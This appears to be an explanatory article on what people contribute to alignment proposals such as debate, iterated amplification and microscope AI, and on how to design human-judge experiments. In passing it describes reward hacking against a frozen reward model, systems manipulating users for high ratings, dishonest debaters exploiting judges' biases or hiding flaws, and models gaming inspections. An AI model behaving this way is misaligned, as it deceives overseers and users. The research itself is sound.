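# Human data for AI alignment: what debate, iterated amplification and microscope AI need from people

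## What people supply in debate, amplification and microscope AI

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of it depends on human data, which includes judgements, decompositions of hard questions, interpretations and examples that people produce so that researchers can train a model or test an alignment proposal. The kind of work people do depends heavily on the proposal. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers, needs a judge. Iterated amplification needs someone who can split a hard question into easier ones. In microscope AI, researchers aim to learn from a model by studying its insides, which needs people who can interpret what their tools show.

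### The training signal

To train a model on a task, a developer needs a training signal, which measures how well the model is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can determine who won a game of Go, but judging whether a car is being driven well takes a person, who either demonstrates the task or evaluates the attempt. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can neither do these tasks nor take in enough of the work to judge it. Long-run results would eventually provide a signal, but learning from them would be slow because measures such as economic growth take several years to collect. Developers could use a more convenient proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction,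 but a system that learns to maximise it may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings.

Where people can judge an attempt, a common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In RLHF, the reward comes from people's judgements of the model's outputs. People are too slow to judge every output, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements and do most of the scoring. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe this as a division of labour in which the reward model learns what to achieve from people's feedback, and the main model learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. They assume that models can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks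 judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, because a bare answer gives the user little to check, but Leike and colleagues expect it to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation.

People need to keep rating outputs while the model trains. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores for the agent kept rising while the agent's real game score plummeted. This is reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Fresh feedback during training gives people a chance to notice and correct it. A variant of the method, RLAIF, takes the reward from an AI judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes both methods as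 common in post-training, the stage that shapes a model after its initial training. It also calls them unstable, because human labels are expensive and often date from before the training run, and an AI judge's labels can be brittle or open to exploitation.

Ordinary ratings are of little use once the work exceeds what the rater can assess. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not assess unaided. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compare two older definitions. The first, from Amodei and colleagues (2016), concerns how to make good use of limited human oversight. The second, from Bowman and colleagues (2022), concerns how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A reviewer can face the first problem without the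 second, since she may lose track of work that she would understand if she had time to read it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does, and point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

### Where the person acts in each proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose a game with five steps:

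1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each agent learns to maximise its chance of winning.

The person judges the debate at step 4, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali appeals because it is warmer, but the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge has to settle only the single line of argument that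 two strong opponents end on, rather than survey everything that bears on the choice. The scheme depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical claim. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and give its answer, so the judge is needed only during training.

In iterated amplification, the person contributes earlier, while the answer is being produced. Christiano and colleagues give a human expert a hard question and several copies of the model in training. The expert poses a subquestion, a copy answers it, and after a few rounds the expert combines the replies into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to produce such answers directly, and the improved model assists the expert again. The expert therefore supplies a decomposition by choosing the subquestions and deciding how to use the replies. Christiano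 and colleagues say a human is necessary because there is no external measure of a good answer. The objective is implicit in how the expert combines the replies, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts.

In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, people still rate a model's outputs, but other models assist them. Suppose developers want a model to write fantasy novels. Without assistance, a person would have to read each novel in full to rate it, which is slow and expensive. Assistant models can instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the person uses these reports to rate the novel. Developers train the assistants in the same way, on ratings of their own simpler work, so people are involved at every level of the hierarchy. People also have to decide which aspects of the novel the assistants should cover.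 Leaving one out is risky, because training may push the neglected aspect in any direction.

In adversarial training, people write or search for inputs that make the model behave badly, called adversarial examples, and developers train the model to behave properly on them. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, mostly treats adversarial training as a safety check to combine with other proposals. In a version called relaxed adversarial training, a person, helped by a copy of the model, estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and developers train the model to lower that estimate. Hubinger warns that training of this kind could produce a model that passes the inspection without meeting the condition the inspection was meant to check.

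In microscope AI, people do their main work after the model is trained. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) outlines the plan, based on Hubinger's interpretation of the thinking of Olah, then an interpretability researcher at OpenAI. Researchers train a model to predict some body of data, use interpretability tools to put its internal activity into a form people can inspect, and use what they learn to guide decisions in the world. With Google Translate, for instance, people could study the knowledge of language stored inside the model as well as use its translations. Olah himself thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act on their own.

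Microscope AI needs people mainly to interpret a model and hardly at all to supply training data, because people use the findings to make decisions and need never feed them back into the model. Interpretability can also be used in training. Hubinger's account of Olah's views describes giving a model feedback on how it reached an output, much as teachers ask students to show their working. That is a separate idea, and it carries the risk that the model may come to look transparent without being so.

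### The five tasks

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has turned these roles into something closer to a job description. Its guide, *Data collection for AI alignment*, lists five tasks:

- judging whether a critique of an argument is a good one;
- splitting a difficult question into easier subquestions;
- examining the output of tools that interpret neural networks;
- using one model to help judge how good or bad another model's outputs are;
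- finding ways to make models behave badly, for example by writing adversarial examples by hand.

80,000 Hours says its guide is based on a shallow investigation. The tasks do not match the proposals one to one. For example, a person who examines interpretability output may be working on microscope AI or checking a model trained by some other method. The guide also lists microscope AI among the approaches that require people to give data to machine learning models, but that description suits debate and amplification much better. The table lists what the person provides separately from what happens to it next, and includes RLHF for comparison.

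| Proposal | What the person supplies | Form | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | An opinion of the model's outputs | Ratings or comparisons | Trains the reward model |
| Debate | A decision on which debater won | One verdict per debate | Rewards the winning debater |
| Iterated amplification | A way through a hard question | Subquestions and a combined answer | Gives the model answers to learn from |
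| Recursive reward modelling | An assessment made with the help of other models | Ratings, and a choice of aspects to assess | Trains the reward model for a more capable system |
| Adversarial training | Ways to make the model fail | Inputs, and judgements of what counts as failure | Trains the model to stop failing, or tests it before release |
| Microscope AI | An interpretation of the model's insides | Findings | Guides people's own decisions |

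### Training signal, evidence and practice

Developers can use a contractor's verdict on a debate as a training signal, as evidence about whether debate works, or as practice for a time when they really need such verdicts. The verdict looks the same to the contractor in each case. Writers on human data often fail to distinguish these uses, although they differ in how much data they require and which mistakes are acceptable.

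A judgement used as a training signal changes the model. The Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million backed by governments, industry and philanthropy, is most concerned about systematic error in these judgements. A mistake that many raters share matters more than an occasional slip. Raters have limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, and a model trained on their judgements may learn these too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate as a way to label rewards for training, and contrasts this with the more usual experiments, which test whether debate helps a judge or recovers the right answer.

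Researchers can use people's judgements as evidence about a proposal without training a model on them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.61% after it, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). On related subtopics it rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but this increase was not significant (p = 1.0), so it gives no statistical support to the claim that the benefit carries over. People can also take the models' place in an experiment, which can reveal flaws in a protocol before anyone trains a model on the verdicts. The Alignment Project recommends this wherever language models are still too weak to carry out a protocol. It cites earlier OpenAI studies with human participants in which malicious debaters could win through ambiguous language or through arguments whose flaws were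 hard to find.

Some results that might seem to support a proposal involve no human data. In the amplification experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a hand-coded algorithm played the expert's part, and they say the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of ways to make AI agents reliable, still describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale.

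The argument from practice concerns future needs. 80,000 Hours suggests that companies will find it easier to adopt a good alignment technique if the systems for recruiting people and collecting their data already exist. *High-quality human data*, a 2022 project idea for the Future Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, describes a possible "crunch time" when developers might need moderately large amounts of human data very quickly, or people who could check a great volume of interpretability output very reliably. An organisation can't achieve that speed or reliability without preparing in advance.

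An organisation supplying human data for alignment was among the winning ideas in the Future Fund's competition, but the case for building one turned out weaker than the idea's popularity suggested. In *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org*, L Rudolf L and Putz (2022) describe spending about half a summer exploring the idea, mostly by interviewing alignment researchers as potential customers. They found no need that research teams wanted to outsource and that existing suppliers such as Surge left unfilled, and they dropped the plan. Their interviews measured demand for a new supplier in 2022, not whether the alignment proposals need people. Demand at the leading companies may have changed since then, but Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production.

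People may also do a different task at deployment than in training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This resembles consultancy, the usual comparison condition in debate experiments, in which a single adviser argues for one assigned answer. A team that has practised judging debates may not have practised this kind of oversight.

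### How many proposals need human data

*High-quality human data* states that most proposals for aligning advanced AI need high-quality human data. 80,000 Hours makes the weaker claim that "a sizeable subset" does. Neither gives a count, but Hubinger's overview makes one possible by describing eleven proposals in the same format. In the table, "aided" means that the person has a model's help.

| Hubinger's proposal | Training signal from people | Who checks the model for dangerous behaviour |
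|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | None | People |
| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | Aided answers to questions | Aided people, at intervals |
| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Aided answers to questions | Aided people, throughout training |
| Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Aided approval of the model's answers | Aided people, throughout training |
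| Microscope AI | None | People |
| STEM AI (a model trained only on science, engineering and mathematics) | None | People |
| Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools | Unaided feedback on behaviour | People |
| Recursive reward modelling with relaxed adversarial training | Aided feedback on behaviour | Aided people, throughout training |
| Debate with transparency tools | Verdicts on debates | The debaters, who show the judge what they find |
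| Amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective | Aided answers, and aided performance in a task environment | Aided people, throughout training |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | Aided answers, and aided predictions of a second model's actions | Aided people, throughout training |

People supply a training signal in eight of the eleven, so "most" is correct on a literal count. In the other three, they only inspect the model: microscope AI, STEM AI and reinforcement learning with transparency tools. Hubinger allows that developers could also reward the model in the last of these for following human instructions.

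Of the eight proposals that train on human input, five are versions of amplification, and Hubinger describes recursive reward modelling as effectively another form of it. If all six count as one kind of proposal, three kinds train on human input (amplification, narrow reward modelling and debate) and three do not. The work people would do also differs. Four of the eight need people who can answer questions by splitting them up, three need ratings or approval, and only debate needs verdicts on arguments.

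How many of the eleven proposals rely on human data depends on what counts as human data. *High-quality human data* includes examining interpretability output as an example, and on that reading all eleven qualify. But the last column of the table is full partly because Hubinger set out to give every proposal some safeguard for inner alignment (whether a trained model really pursues the objective its developers trained it on), and in this overview the safeguard nearly always involves inspection. A stricter reading, based on the phrase "complex tasks" in the 2022 claim, might leave out narrow reward modelling, where people give ordinary feedback in a limited domain, and seven proposals would remain.

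Hubinger says his list does not cover every proposal, and he leaves out approaches that do not build advanced AI through machine learning, such as global coordination against building it. Counting those would make "most" harder to defend. He also finished the list in May 2020, so it has no entry for AI control, a later line of work that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they intend to subvert their overseers. Control needs people as auditors. The Alignment Project expects that a person will eventually have to confirm any costly action prompted by an automated filter, and that auditors of automated AI research will often be reading unfamiliar code.

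## Designing an experiment with human participants

Whether debate works depends partly on how well people judge it. Theorems about idealised judges and experiments with language models as judges don't show whether a real person will notice a false step or resist an argument that confirms what she already thinks. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that alignment research therefore needs experiments on people.

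Debate relies on the hypothesis that the best way to win is to give true and useful answers, and whether this holds depends on the judge. A biased judge who is willing to change her mind can do better with a debate than alone, because the honest debater has a reason to point out the bias. If she clings to the bias, the dishonest debater can easily win by exploiting it, and will learn to do so in training. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and misleads those below it, but they called this an intuition and did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

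Experiments with a language model as the judge are not enough to establish how human judges would respond. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) lists the lack of human judges as a limitation, particularly for subjective questions, where the judge's prior beliefs matter a lot. Models and people can also respond differently to the same protocol. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate made people more accurate but gave most of the AI judges no comparable benefit.

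### People in the role of the AI

In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people instead, two as debaters and a third as the judge. A social scientist could run such an experiment without training in machine learning, because it involves none. It would test whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. Debaters picked at random may not show this, because they might lose when they lie only for lack of practice. Irving and Askell therefore suggested letting debaters train against each other and keeping those who win more often, though someone might still find a better way to lie.

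Irving and Askell tried debate informally with people. In one game, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and one pixel that each revealed at the end. The honest player usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, since people find it hard to invent details quickly. Irving and Askell call such clues "tells", and an AI system might not have them. They also held debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In the first, even the layperson in the room took the liar for the honest debater, because the layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never realised it. In the second, judges could ask questions throughout, and every judge chose correctly.

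Now that language models are capable enough to debate, the original reason for using human debaters is gone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) still relied mainly on people, most of them from New York University's debate team. It also tried GPT-4, which was so poor at defending wrong answers that judges did better when it was lying than when it was honest. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models for every debater, which made it possible to control the debaters' skill and match a model against a copy of itself. With model debaters, researchers no longer have to find experts who can also lie well, retrain debaters for each new task, or worry about tells such as tone of voice.

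Debate experiments still need good liars, and current models may not be good enough. Khan and colleagues caution that their debaters had been trained in a way that favours honesty, so the results may not carry over to a model that sets out to deceive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* had to instruct each debater to keep to one consistent line of argument, because two models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same position in different words. Human debaters remain useful when a researcher suspects that a model is a poor liar, because a poor liar makes any protocol look safer than it is.

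### Choosing the questions

The experimenter has to know the right answer without the judge knowing it. Irving and Askell add several other conditions. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and the debaters have to know more than the judge. A full proof of the answer should be too long to fit in the debate, or one side could write it out. The judge also needs some facts she can check. If only the debaters saw how a coin landed, for instance, she would have no way to judge a debate about the result. These conditions are hard to meet together, because the experimenter often cannot be sure of the answer to a question that is hard enough to be interesting.

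Sandwiching is a general design for these experiments. The experimenter picks a task on which a model knows more than the participants but less than available experts. The participants try to get good answers out of the model, and the experimenter compares those answers with the experts'. Michael and colleagues trace the idea to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, which Bowman and colleagues put into practice the following year. The experts must not help the participants during the task, because the experiment stands in for a future in which nobody has the expertise to help. The design can't test that future directly, because no one could mark the answers if a model knew more than every expert. A researcher therefore has to assume that a method that works for laypeople overseeing today's models will also work for experts overseeing much stronger ones.

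A second approach is to create the gap in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They chose questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story, to avoid easy ones, and that every reader with unlimited time got right, to avoid ones with no clear answer. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. No one judged two questions about the same story, because the first debate might have given away the answer to the second.

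Hiding a text from the judge tests only the advantage of having more information. Khan and colleagues point out that future models may also reason better than the judge. The design also depends on the quotations. Without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge could not tell. Many real disputes have no single document that settles them. Because the stories are fiction, judges start with no strong opinion about the answer, so the experiment does not show how well debate works against a belief the judge already holds.

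When an experiment asks about obscure facts in the real world, participants' existing beliefs can affect their answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* used ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know much about, with ten pairs of true and false statements about each. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept the false statement that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. In fact, the policy restricted an existing market. The debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model arguing in front of people without expertise in the subject, and had no hidden text or access to the right answers. This is closer to the situation that debate is meant for, but the size of the gap in ability between debater and judge is less certain. The researchers infer it from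 the model's benchmark results, and the model may not know the truth about each statement.

### Choosing the comparisons

If judges reach 75% accuracy after a debate, the researcher needs to know how accurate they would have been without it. The simplest comparison is with people who see only the question and the two possible answers. Guessing would give them 50%, but in the experiment by Khan and colleagues such people scored 60%, presumably because the wording of the questions or answers contained clues. A researcher who assumed a baseline of 50% would have overestimated the benefit of debate by ten percentage points.

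Experimenters can measure what the second debater adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge has only one adviser. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the correct answer to defend half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The judge questioned the consultant without knowing which it was. They describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF, where a rater who cannot tell true outputs from false ones may reward whatever sounds true. The comparison is harsh because an ordinary AI assistant may be right far more than half the time, and nobody orders it to defend a mistake. If debate beats consultancy, an opponent helps against an adviser who may be lying. That result would not show that debate beats the ordinary use of a fairly honest model. It would not even show that debate beats having no help, because a persuasive consultant can leave people worse off than they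 started.

The conditions should otherwise be as alike as possible. A debate has two speakers, so it would normally give the judge twice as much to read. Khan and colleagues therefore allowed a consultant 300 words per turn and each debater 150, so every three-round transcript was at most 900 words. Speaking order should also be controlled. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, both sides wrote each round at the same time, and the researchers ran every debate twice with the order of the arguments swapped.

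The third comparison is with experts, whose accuracy sets a ceiling on what a judge could be expected to achieve. The ceiling is usually below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Michael and colleagues asked debaters, who had read the stories, whether the official answers were right, and their replies suggested a ceiling of about 92.5%. Khan and colleagues used a figure of 89% from the people who built the question set instead of testing experts themselves. Because Khan and colleagues had kept only the clearer questions, they expected the true ceiling to be higher.

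A researcher can combine the floor, the ceiling and the result in one number, the performance gap recovered. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits it to Burns and colleagues (2023), who used it to measure how much a strong model could learn from a weaker model's labels. Applied to human judges, the formula is:

share of gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − unaided accuracy) ÷ (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

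Suppose judges score 60% unaided and 75% after a debate, while experts score 90%. Debate has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half the gap between the unaided judges and the experts. A value of 0 means the protocol added nothing, 1 means the judges did as well as the experts, and a negative value means the judges did worse than they had unaided. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out that the measure is invalid if the floor (here, the unaided score) is higher than the ceiling (the experts' score).

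The share of the gap recovered is only as reliable as the three accuracies used to calculate it. With the 60% floor that Khan and colleagues found, a judge who scored 75% would have recovered 52% of the gap if the ceiling were 89%, but only 43% if it were 95%. Errors in the estimates matter most when the gap is small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes a check of this problem for AI models on mathematics questions. The gap was 8.2 percentage points on a 500-question test and 10.8 on a larger one, almost a third more, even though the two tests gave similar accuracies. Researchers should therefore report the three accuracies alongside the share.

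### Separating learning from prior belief

A judge who picks the right answer after a debate may have already known it. A researcher can avoid this by choosing questions on which nobody could have an opinion beforehand. Michael and colleagues asked judges for a probability before each debate, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. If people might already know something, the researcher can give the questions to a separate group who see no debate, as Khan and colleagues did, or ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

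Comparing judges who see a debate with a separate group who don't shows only the difference in average scores. If both groups score 60%, the debate may have changed nobody's mind, or it may have corrected twenty people and misled twenty others. Asking the same people before and after the debate distinguishes these cases. It also allows a more sensitive test, McNemar's test, which ignores everyone whose answer stayed right or stayed wrong and compares the number corrected with the number misled. But people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, or may guess that the experimenter wants them to.

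*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* used the before-and-after method, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Even so, accuracy before the session was 41.3% in the group that then read a debate and 51.25% in the group that went on to a consultancy. If the debate group had ignored the debate and guessed at random, its expected accuracy would have risen to about 50%. Some of its improvement may therefore reflect its low starting accuracy, so it is useful to compare the groups' final accuracy as well as their gains.

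Asking judges for probabilities gives a finer measure than asking them to choose an answer. Michael and colleagues measured how much a judge learned by dividing her final probability for the correct answer by her initial one and taking the base-2 logarithm. A judge who moves from 50% to 80% gains log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.68 bits of information, and one who moves from 50% to 20% loses about 1.32 bits. A judge who gives the correct answer 80% both before and after the debate scores zero, although she would be counted as correct if she had only been asked to choose.

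### Setting the sample size

Suppose that people answer 60% of questions correctly without help, and that a researcher wants to know whether debate raises this to 70%. The standard calculation requires two further decisions. A significance level of 5% means accepting a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. A power of 80% means wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ and p₂ for the two accuracies, the number of people needed in each group is:

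n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The figures 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The square brackets measure how much individual right-or-wrong answers vary. For a rise from 60% to 70%:

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353.2

The researcher needs 354 people per group, or 708 in all, each giving one judgement. The sample size depends heavily on the difference she hopes to find, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% would take only 79 people per group, while detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take 1,468.

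Published experiments are often smaller than this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* based its sample size on an advance calculation that it needed at least 200 people, assuming a "medium" effect. The calculation was for a more complicated test, of whether a protocol's effect depends on prior belief. But on the scale it used, a medium difference between two groups of judges near 50% accuracy is about 25 percentage points, and many worthwhile improvements would be smaller. The study recruited 507 people across five conditions. Accuracy differed by only 0.8 points between people questioned on the subtopic they had read about and people questioned on a related one, which the paper interprets as a sign that the benefit carries over. The 95% confidence interval ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the data are also compatible with a large difference.

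Splitting the participants further makes effects harder to detect. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four persuasive tricks, such as padding an argument with jargon. They planned for 320 people to read a manipulated debate, 80 for each trick. The combined effect of the tricks was statistically significant, but none of the individual effects was, although the four estimates were similar in size. Liu and colleagues had registered the combined test as their main hypothesis before collecting the data, so nobody could suspect them of choosing it because of the results.

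The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent. Researchers often ask each person for many judgements because training a judge takes time, but one person's judgements tend to be similar, because a careful reader will do better on most questions than a careless one. The usual correction divides the number of judgements by the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of judgements per person and r is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 708 judgements carry as much information as about 244 independent ones. The chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 70% then falls from 80% to about 38%.

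To get back to 80%, the researcher would need about 104 people giving 20 judgements each, instead of 35. Asking the original 35 for more judgements would not be enough. At a correlation of 0.1, one person's judgements can never count for more than 10 independent ones, however many she makes, so 35 people can never count for more than 350. The experiments described here differ widely in this respect:

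| Experiment | People judging | Judgements | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | 413 | 22 |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 953 | 45 |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 | 369 | 1 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 507 | 507 | 1 |

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical tests treat sessions as independent when they are not quite, and they provide additional checks. This matters because their main comparison, between human debate and human consultancy, gave p = 0.04, and a design effect of only 1.1 would have pushed it above the usual limit of 0.05. However, the true correction could be smaller than the formula suggests, because the formula is for studies where each person works under only one protocol. If the same people judge both debates and consultancies, a careful judge raises the accuracy of both,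 and much of her influence cancels out in the comparison.

An experiment can reuse questions as well as participants. Liu and colleagues avoided reusing participants by asking each for a single verdict, but all 369 judged debates about the same four detective stories. Adding participants would make the estimate for these stories more precise, but the researchers would need more stories to find out whether the effect holds beyond those four.

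## How many human judgements each proposal needs

The human time needed to train a model under a proposal depends on how much a person must inspect to decide a single case, such as one debate, and on how many cases people must decide before the model has learned its task. One can be small while the other is large, since a debate might take two minutes to judge while training takes a million debates. With microscope AI, people don't have to decide any cases to train the model. For debate, theorists know much more about how much a judge must inspect than about how many debates training requires.

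### What a judge has to inspect

Irving and colleagues illustrate the possible saving with a debate about prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A judge who can test one number at a time would need about a million tests to answer it alone. With two debaters, whom researchers usually call Alice and Bob, she needs only one:

1. Alice states the total, and how many of the primes lie in each half of the range.
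2. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total.
3. Bob picks a half whose count he disputes.
4. Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and the process repeats until one number remains.
5. The judge tests that number, and Alice wins if she was right about whether it is prime.

The correct total is 82,025. If Alice claims 82,026, at least one of her counts for the two halves must also be wrong, because the correct counts would not add up to her total. Bob picks a wrong half, and after 20 halvings the error is confined to a single number. Doubling the range would add only one round. The judge never has to count primes, but this depends on Bob being able to do the whole calculation, since he has to know which half is wrong.

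Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the judge is a computer program with limited running time. The judge can solve some problems alone. If one debater supplies evidence, it can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With a full debate, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Here "limited" and "moderate" mean growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE includes counting primes and playing perfect Go with a limit on the number of turns.

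The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge never makes a mistake in her small task. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. They also consider a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred. In theory, following three at a time is enough, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score. A real person who can't follow the whole debate may make more mistakes.

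In theory, iterated amplification can handle roughly the same problems as debate, but it may take more steps. Suppose the task is to choose the best of 1,024 holiday destinations, and a person can compare two at a time. In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge makes one comparison. Amplification needs something like a knockout tournament with ten rounds, though copies of the model can do most of the comparing. Irving and colleagues note that amplification can match debate here if the model that asks the subquestions is trained to expose mistakes in the answers.

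### When the steps need human judgement

Deciding what a clause in a contract means takes human judgement, unlike testing whether a number is prime. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) counts how many such judgements people must make to settle one debate. A debate is "doubly efficient" if the honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either debater. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgements is constant, so a thousand-page contract needs no more judgements than a ten-page one.

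But people's answers vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol in which Alice predicts how people will respond. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and she estimates a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in one study. If Bob challenges this estimate, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small errors. If each probability along the way is off by at most 0.01, the probability of the final answer can be off by up to K × 0.01.

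A constant number of judgements can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol compares the raters' share with Alice's estimate to within 1/600, which takes 192 × 150² × ln 100 ratings, or about 20 million, to settle one challenge. Researchers rarely try to keep such numbers low in proofs of this kind, and a version that the researchers checked by computer uses different ones. But any version needs more ratings to get a more precise estimate. With a panel of 100 raters, an estimate of 75% would have a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points.

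During training, the debaters predict human judgements for themselves, so people supply only the ones that the judge asks for. After training, Alice and Bob still debate, but without human involvement, and Alice's answer stands unless Bob finds a fault. The method works only if a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument. Otherwise a dishonest debater might produce an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that the honest debater cannot find in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not settle what happens if people answer some questions wrongly.

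### Counting what the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use a finer unit, the number of bits (zeros and ones) that the judge reads. They consider yes-or-no questions about an input of n bits. The Debate Query Complexity of a question is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to be sure of deciding correctly when the honest debater plays well. The debate can be much longer than the part the judge reads.

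If every bit of an n-bit input can affect the answer, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits. Each bit she reads is a 0 or a 1 and can determine where she looks next, so with ℓ reads there are fewer than 2^ℓ places where she might look. All n input bits must be among those places, so 2^ℓ has to be greater than n. For an input of a million bits, she has to read at least 20.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove two upper bounds by treating the question as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that turns the input into an answer. The first depends on the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from input to answer. The debaters trace a path back from the answer, taking turns to choose the wire that supports their side. The judge reads their choices and the input bit at the end of the path, at most depth + 1 bits in total.

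The second bound depends on the circuit's size, or total number of gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(size) bits, then compares its output with its two inputs, which takes three more. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge therefore reads about 23 bits, even if the circuit's depth is also close to a million.

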